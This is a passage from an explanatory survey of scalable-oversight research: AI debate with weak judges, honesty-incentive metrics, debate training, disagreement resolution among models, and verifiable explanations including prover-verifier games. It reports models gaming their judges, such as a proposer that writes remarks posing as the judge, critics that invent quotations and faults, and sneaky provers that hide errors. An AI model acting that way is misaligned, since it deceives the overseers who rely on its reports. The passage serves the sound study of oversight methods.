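| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and those are the mistakes that matter most in training. The share of right answers the judge rejected hardly changed.

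The benefit didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. On the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which gave and defended its own answer. This made no significant difference for the larger pair and made the smaller judge worse.

The full debates included two rounds of speeches after the critic's first message, but leaving them out made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict with and without the speeches 94% to 99% of the time. The shorter version was also cheaper, at about $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55 for the Opus pair.

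### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it.

The larger Qwen pair illustrates the first condition. The judge had a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it saw only the answer, while the critic's own verdicts scored about 0.86. After reading the critic's first message, the judge scored 0.85. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, or barely better. Checking an answer was easier than producing one for the stronger model in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing, so that alone isn't enough.

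For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairs that gained, judges did this 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did it 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% in debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. If the critic is no better than the judge, debate probably won't help much even if the judge checks everything. A judge who blindly copied a better critic would also improve, up to the critic's score, and the judges that improved did end up within three points of their critics. The transcript reviews suggest that they weren't just copying, but no person has checked those reviews. Because they had only five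 pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

They also found that the size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and to trace an example through the code. They removed four blocks of such instructions, and also tried a stronger judge, using the same debates each time.

| Judge and prompt, with Qwen3.5-122B as debater | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
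|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 (not significant) |

A better prompt or a better judge raised consultancy scores but barely changed debate scores. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy. The Opus and Gemini gains might also shrink with a simpler prompt, but nobody has rerun those pairs to check. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse with the simpler prompt in every format, partly because it often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

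Telling a judge to look for a failing case can lead it to invent one. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters described it correctly, but the judge rejected it because it thought the program could write to position −1 of a list. The line just before the write prevents that.

Critics also made up faults, rejecting a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming debates but in less than 2% of puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily make a false account of what a program does plausible to a judge who can't run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

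### Two transcripts

One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. A vertex's subtree consists of that vertex and everything below it. The total is smallest when all the other vertices are attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have size 1, for a total of 2*n* − 1.

The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but it should have rejected all totals below 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, no valid tree exists because the total must be at least 5. The program printed "Yes" and a tree whose total was 5.

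When the judge saw only the program, it retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the fault and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the lower bound. In their summary in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they also credit it with giving a failing case.

The full transcript doesn't support this. The critic endorsed the faulty program in its first message and in both of its speeches. While composing the first speech, it worked out the bound of 2*n* − 1 and realized that the program might be wrong. But the rules didn't let it change sides, and it decided, "I must argue that the solution handles these cases". Its private reasoning leaked into the speech, and the proposer's reply refers to the critic's concerns about the boundary. The judge may have taken a hint from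 this, but it came up with the failing case itself.

Something similar happened in the puzzle debate that Elasky and colleagues present as a success. The critic noticed a suspicious second copy of the input in the proposer's grid, but then dismissed its own objection and endorsed the grid. The judge reconsidered the objection, decided that the input appeared only once in each worked example, and correctly rejected the answer. In both cases the critic's verdict was wrong, but a doubt it had dropped was useful. Letting critics change their minds, or report doubts they can't confirm, might help judges more than another round of speeches.

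The other transcript comes from the gpt-oss pair, where debate didn't help. The problem is to find the fewest grid points one must block to cut off every point within distance *n* of the origin from all points farther away. The right answers for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 16. The proposer's program rounds *n* up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which happens to give those three answers.

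The code in the transcript prints 1 if *n* is 0, which is right. The critic objected that the program fails for *n* = 0, but it was describing a different program, one that simply prints 4*n*. The critic even gave the proposer's faulty formula as the correct one. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless write that the objection was correct and that the judge dismissed it by inventing a safeguard that the code didn't have.

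The judge was therefore right to reject the objection, but it then accepted an incorrect program. For *n* = 4, the program prints 16, but the right answer is 20. The judge tested *n* = 10, where the program prints 64 and the right answer is 56, and recorded 64 as the expected answer. The problem statement gives no answer for *n* = 10, so the judge must have taken 64 from the formula it was supposed to be testing.

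This judge did check the critic's objection, but it mistakenly treated the failure of one bad objection as evidence that the answer was right. The critic's first message gave only the verdict "DISAGREE", with no reason. If the gpt-oss critic often did this, it would help explain why its judge checked so little in the shorter debates, where the judge saw only that message.

These discrepancies don't affect the macro-F1 scores, which Elasky and colleagues calculated from the verdicts and the hidden tests. But they are a reason to be cautious about the rates at which judges checked objections, because those rates depend on a model's reading of similar transcripts.

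### Right answers from wrong steps

One failing input proves that a program is wrong, and one wrong cell proves that a puzzle solution is wrong, but a mathematical answer can be right even if a step that led to it is wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a proposer that reached the right number by assuming, without proof, that a certain sequence was the extreme case. The critic accepted the assumption. In another debate, about handing out candy to 25 students, the critic confirmed the proposer's wrong answer of 300.

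A model may give a right answer after bad reasoning because it remembers the answer from its training data. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests this with olympiad problems from the previous few months and reports that models still reached correct answers through nonsensical intermediate steps.

Such answers are also a problem in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, whose judge rules only on the final answer. Once the judge finds a flaw, it can't rely on the proposer's answer and may have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking a small part. Elasky and colleagues plan to try grading each solution against a list of specific requirements, so that an objection to one step can count against the solution even if its final number is right.

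The answer key can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame the tasks, and an automated review found problems in 646 of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test required nine. If the debaters convince the judge that ten is right, the verdict counts as a mistake.

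### Checking a few facts

Judges can also go wrong by checking the wrong things. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of an imaginary continent and debated a question about it. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the model that had read it, a limited number of factual questions. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

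| Questions the judge could ask | Debates the dishonest side won, 70B judge | The same, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, so the larger judge was wrong in 30 debates with two questions and in six with none. In another 39 debates with 20 questions, it made no mistakes.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading reply about something the honest debater had said. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said it had been paid and didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which made the honest debater seem to have lied.

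The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It asked whether a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was correct, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater was right. A better fact-checker would prevent the first kind of error but not this one. The judge has to ask both whether the statement is true and whether the answer would be wrong if the statement were false.

### Does lying pay?

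All the experiments so far in this section measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that this is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be right just as often without checking any answers.

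They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *r* the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

log *p* − log *r*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest.

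In a debate where two equally able models speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we call the model under test. So *r* is 1 − *p*, and the new measure ranks debates in the same order as accuracy. In consultancy the judge hears only one side, so *p* and *r* come from two different conversations. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons of debate and consultancy, which used accuracy, were incorrect.

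They tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version of the score with a maximum of 2, where 0 again means honesty brings no advantage.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The question only | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| A conversation with a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |

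Talking with consultants harmed the judge much more than reading a single argument did, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference here either, although school arithmetic may be too easy to need them.

The objection applies only partly to Elasky's results. A judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 below 0.5, so OpenTrust would do badly on that measure. But Elasky's models were generally trying to give right answers and honest critiques. Good verdicts in that setting don't show that honesty would still be the better strategy if a model were trying to win. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a related problem, because they had to instruct models to argue for false answers. They acknowledge that their measure works only if today's models can imitate a dishonest one reasonably well. The measure is also an average, and they suggest looking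 at the worst cases too, since a single piece of dangerous code could cause a disaster.

### Training the proposer and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues ran a more direct test with mathematics problems. They rewarded a model for convincing the judge and looked at what it learned. This kind of training risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and gets higher rewards for worse answers.

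In their experiment, one model learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge, a weaker model that didn't change during training, voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. For comparison, they also trained a proposer without a critic, and another proposer whose reward depended on whether its answer was correct.

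Without a critic, rewards kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The proposer learned to write remarks as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| What the proposer was rewarded for | Highest accuracy on new problems |
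|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Convincing the judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Giving the right answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but that is only two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On problems with no known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at that point is of little use.

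Two other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. Kenton and colleagues had the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than without the steps, and the reward hacking was eventually worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better made the hacking start sooner. An untrained critic didn't help either, so the critic apparently has to learn along with the proposer.

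The critics trained this way were not especially honest. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

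The critique needed a length limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long responses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces this kind of judge hacking by default. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

They then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to make up quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. A reply from the proposer helped in this setup, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. That may also explain why rebuttals were useless in Elasky's experiment, where the critics had not been trained to mislead their judges.

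The training rewarded right answers even when the instructions asked for wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give false answers. These proposers complied at first but began to ignore the instruction as training continued, and they eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is encouraging, though a model that gives wrong answers only because it was instructed to is probably much easier to correct than one whose own goals lead it to deceive.

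Nobody knows yet whether these results will hold elsewhere. The experiment covered only mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking get worse in a similar experiment with easier problems and a different model.

In a final test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and used the correct answers to reward it. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard for the critic to change.

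## Two models narrowing their disagreement to one point

In Elasky's programming debate, the critic began to doubt the program it had endorsed, but the rules didn't let it change sides. Disagreement resolution lets both models change sides. They compare their reasoning and look for the crux, a disputed premise, inference or sub-question that would change at least one model's answer if it were settled. The models then either agree or give the judge a narrower dispute to decide.

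### Double crux

The idea comes from double crux, a conversation technique that Duncan Sabien described in an essay for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Suppose Alice thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and Bob thinks they shouldn't. Alice believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and Bob doesn't. This belief is a double crux if Alice would stop supporting uniforms on learning that it was false, and Bob would accept them on learning that it was true. They can then stop arguing about uniforms in general and look for evidence of whether uniforms have this effect. CFAR counts this as progress even before they settle the question, because both now agree on what would decide it.

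Many disagreements can't be narrowed to one point, because people often have several independent reasons for a belief. The essay acknowledges that someone might have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Narrowing a disagreement also requires good faith, because people in an ordinary argument have an incentive to hide what their beliefs depend on so that opponents don't know where to attack.

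A model may be unable to predict which facts its answer depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from scouting reports. They compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which each pair differed. The model also tried to predict those questions in advance from the same reports. For one game, it predicted that free throws might matter, but its forecasts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

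Reber and colleagues grouped together questions with the same meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted question and an actual one, compared with the 39.2% expected if the two lists had been random samples from the same pool. Extracting the questions from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many. These results support comparing two lines of reasoning, as disagreement resolution does, over asking one model what its answer depends on. However, Reber and colleagues didn't test whether settling the questions they found would change a forecast, or whether knowing them helps people decide.

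### Up to five turns

Yuyang Jiang, Chacha Chen and colleagues proposed disagreement resolution in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They based the judge's role partly on mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

Two models first answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point where the two conflict, and says which side has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns. The judge then gives a final answer, and can reject an answer that both models support.

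In one example, two models had to give an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, which is right because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, and its working included 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. In the first turn each model adopted the other's answer, and in the second they both switched back. In the third, Claude pointed out the unused 7 and kept its answer, while GPT-4o switched to 3/7. GPT-4o reported high confidence in all three turns, although it changed its answer in each.

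The unused 7 is a good crux because anyone can check it by counting. But the judge's published prompt contains only the models' latest answers and reasoning, the number of turns and whether the models agree, not their lists of conflicts. The models also have to list every conflict, but they don't have to say which ones would change an answer. So the protocol encourages models to find a crux, but it doesn't isolate one for the judge to check.

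In debate, a model that concedes loses, so it has an incentive to keep defending an answer after finding a flaw in it. In disagreement resolution, both models are supposed to work toward the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces competition with cooperation. So far, though, Jiang and colleagues have only instructed models to cooperate. They haven't trained any with this protocol, and a reward for reaching agreement might just teach models to agree, whether or not the answer is right.

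### Better than debate, but not always better than one model

Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. They kept 620 questions on which the paired models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds.

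| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| The result of disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *No judge: always use the stronger model's first answer* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

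Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair, and 8 of these gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was 27.5 percentage points, when Gemma judged GLM and Kimi on GPQA.

Debate did very badly here, so it is easy to beat. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. For the first pair, reading separate arguments worked better than either protocol.

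Always trusting the stronger model would also have worked slightly better on average than disagreement resolution. But a user might not know which model is stronger, and Jiang and colleagues ran a fairer test with questions that each model got right about half the time. On those questions, disagreement resolution averaged about 59%, somewhat better than picking one of the models at random, and debate averaged about 42%.

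The advantage over debate also depends on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they answered each set of questions alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from debates that weaker ones can't follow.

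### How much did the judge do?

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge's accuracy with a formula. Let *T* be the share of questions on which both models end up with the right answer, and *D* the share on which they still disagree. Let *q* be the judge's chance of choosing correctly when they disagree. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is about

*T* + *D* × *q*.

Only the second term involves a choice between two answers. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models still disagreed at the end of 12 of the 619 completed discussions, so *D* was about 2%. They agreed in the other 607, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those.

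Removing this judge, accepting every agreement and tossing a coin for the remaining 12 questions would change accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points at most. Disagreement resolution beat debate by about ten points with the same judge, so nearly all of that gain came from the models agreeing. The judge did hardly any checking, and the experiment provides very little evidence about whether a clearly stated crux helps a judge decide. To test this, one could stop the models from changing their answers, give some judges the crux and others the full arguments, and compare their verdicts.

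A judge who always accepts the models' agreement can also end up with a worse answer. Jiang and colleagues also prove that such a protocol can be guaranteed to help only if the judge is less capable than at least one of the models. Otherwise, two weak models could agree on a wrong answer and lead a better judge to accept it.

### The agreement trap

When both models settle on the wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap. The published accuracies imply that this happened in at least 215 of the 607 agreements, or 35%, and that GPT-4o-mini accepted the wrong answer each time. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude began with the right answer to 56 of 88 questions, but after Claude talked to GPT-4o, the judge's final answer was right on only 34.

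How often the models changed their minds helps explain this. The figures below follow from the published frequencies of each kind of move.

| Model | Chance per turn of giving up a right answer | Chance per turn of giving up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. Kimi was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which probably explains much of the second pair's better result.

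The main theorem in favor of disagreement resolution assumes that the models are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Jiang and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, β. They treat high, medium and low confidence as probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, then average the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

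The proof shows that both models end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, which exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625. The four models scored between 0.24 and 0.27 on average over all their turns, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would score exactly 0.0625, because the highest possible confidence is 75%, so the bound can never exceed 50%. The theorem may be correct, but it can't explain why these models did better than debate.

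The other main assumption is that at least one model starts with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues ensured this by choosing the questions, but a user can't. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models discuss 4,158 exam questions over four rounds, without excluding any. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those discussions (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. On another 117 questions, the models agreed on a wrong answer from the start, so there was no crux to find.

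Disagreement among models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but discussion can remove that warning. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then let them see each other's verdicts and reasons. On 291 programs, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, at least one model dissented from 16 of the majority's 24 wrong verdicts. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

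Most of this agreement didn't depend on the models' arguments. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as in the full discussion. Showing them the verdicts without the reasons raised that figure to 91.5%. The result may not carry over directly to a disagreement between two models, since they have no majority to follow, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when models agree quickly.

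Shu recommends checking answers before the models reconsider them or see each other's. Wang and colleagues instead let the models talk, then average the probabilities they give to each possible answer. If more than one answer remains plausible, a person decides. They set the cutoff for "plausible" using questions with known answers. This method would have sent a person 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, and 31.9% of the cases where they agreed on the right one. On law questions, it flagged nearly everything, including 95.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. Requiring an average probability of at least 95% for the top answer worked about as well overall.

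### When one model is lying

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that if a model is fundamentally dishonest, debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable". Their results give this some support, since judges of their debates did no better than chance even though nobody had trained the models to deceive.

Neither protocol helps if both models lie and support the same answer. If only one lies, though, the protocols are vulnerable in different ways. In debate, the other model opposes the liar until the end, and the theoretical guarantees cover any strategy the liar might use, provided the honest side is capable enough. In disagreement resolution, the honest model can give in, so a liar could refuse to change its answer and wait. Claude gave up a right answer in 44% of the turns in which it held one. The judge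 would then see two models in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini rejected only two of 607 such agreements.

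## Explanations written to be checked by their readers

Most people who use a language model have no second model to argue against its answers. They read an answer and its explanation, then decide whether to accept the answer. This makes them the judge, but everything they read comes from the model they are judging.

Research on AI explanations, known as explainable AI, had produced confusing results by 2023. Explanations often made people trust an AI more without improving their decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that this happens because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer.

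### Why most explanations don't improve decisions

Fok and Weld consider a person who gets a recommendation from an AI and then makes the final decision. The goal is complementary performance, where the two together do better than either would alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who can't check a recommendation has to accept it on trust or solve the problem alone. Trust gives the AI's accuracy and working alone gives the person's, so neither beats both.
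2. Someone who can check it keeps the right recommendations and does the work only where the AI was wrong.
3. Checking has to take less effort than solving the problem, or the explanation saves nothing.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, which seldom shows whether the answer is right.

It follows that most explanations won't produce complementary performance.

In one example, an AI sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, while a person named Avery is right 80% of the time. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, the AI correctly sorts 10% of the pictures and Avery correctly sorts 80% of the rest, for a total of 82%. So even a very inaccurate AI helps a little if people can recognize its mistakes. If the AI were as accurate as Avery, the pair would get 96% right, provided that Avery does as well on the pictures the AI gets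 wrong as on the others.

Mazes fit the theory well. Suppose an AI says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Nobody can check a bare "yes" without solving the maze, but anyone can trace a highlighted route. Tracing can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because a route that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, and there may still be another way out.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation insufficient. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would solve this, but it would do so only if each exit had one route. If there are several, the reader has to trust that the AI drew the shortest route to each exit it rejected.

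For factual questions, a quoted source works much like the route. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading it. Highlighting fails when the question is whether a film review is positive. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly calls this review positive can support its answer by highlighting praise that really is in the review.

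A list of influential features is even less useful for checking. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and gender as the features that mattered most. Readers may become more confident in the prediction if they expected those features, or explain the difference away if they didn't, but the list doesn't help them tell whether the defendant will reoffend. A list occasionally reveals an obvious fault, as when an AI bases a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

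Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations didn't let people check the AI's answer, and the person and AI together didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations allowed checking, and the pair outperformed both. In the other three, the pair outperformed both even though the explanations didn't allow checking, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These three results suggest that the first premise is slightly too strong, because a confidence score can help people judge when to trust an AI even if they can't check its answer.

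The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public. Experiments that vary how hard it is to check an answer are a better test.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Whenever a suggestion was wrong, the route offered to explain it went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

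| What people saw besides the suggested exit | Overreliance, compared with the suggestion alone |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, 50 × 50 maze | Lower |
| Route in words ("left, up, right"), any size | No clear difference |
| Route that stopped at the wall, 50 × 50 maze | Lower |
| Route that turned blue after the wall, 50 × 50 maze | Lower, at 0% |

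In a small maze, tracing the AI's route takes almost as much effort as finding your own. In the largest maze, tracing takes much less effort, and people did trace the route. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, so a patient reader could have checked them just as thoroughly, but following them square by square took too much effort. Whether readers check an explanation therefore depends partly on its format and on how much time they will spend. The stakes also matter. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

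The 0% result comes from only 15 people, who saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total. It also required a program that could identify where the route crossed the wall. A model that could mark its own mistake in blue could have avoided making it, so in practice the mark would have to come from another source, such as a critic.

### Convincingly wrong

Explanations of factual claims can save time even when they don't allow checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages or a short explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages.

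| What people saw | Accuracy | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People were as accurate when they read the explanation as when they read the passages, and they took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice anything odd. Some said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Others found its quotations from the passages convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

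People who read ChatGPT's explanations were right no more often than if they had accepted all its verdicts, 78% of which were correct. Fok and Weld would predict this. Readers can't check a sentence beginning "According to the evidence from Wikipedia" without seeing the evidence, whereas the quotations in debates about a hidden story are verified.

Si and colleagues showed some people explanations for both sides, much like a one-turn debate, and gave others the explanation together with the passages. Both methods reduced overreliance, but neither made people significantly more accurate than the passages alone did.

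A careful reader could still have caught the mistake in one of the two-sided explanations without knowing any astronomy. The claim, which is true, was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT, arguing that the claim was false, wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict it, even though 14 is more than 13.

### Training a model to write for a weak checker

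If readers accept whatever sounds convincing, one response is to train models to write solutions in which mistakes are easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment that began by training a model only to get the right answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Hired raters, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

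The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that typically had about a thousandth of its training computation. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

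The next round started from the original versions of both models, but the verifier's training data now included the latest tricks, so those tricks were less likely to work again.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. All the arithmetic was correct, so only a reader who compared the solution with the question would notice the mistake.

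Over the rounds, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the original model's and considerably more accurate. This is surprising because the training used no human judgments and relied on a small model to stand in for a hurried person.

Training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. It was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

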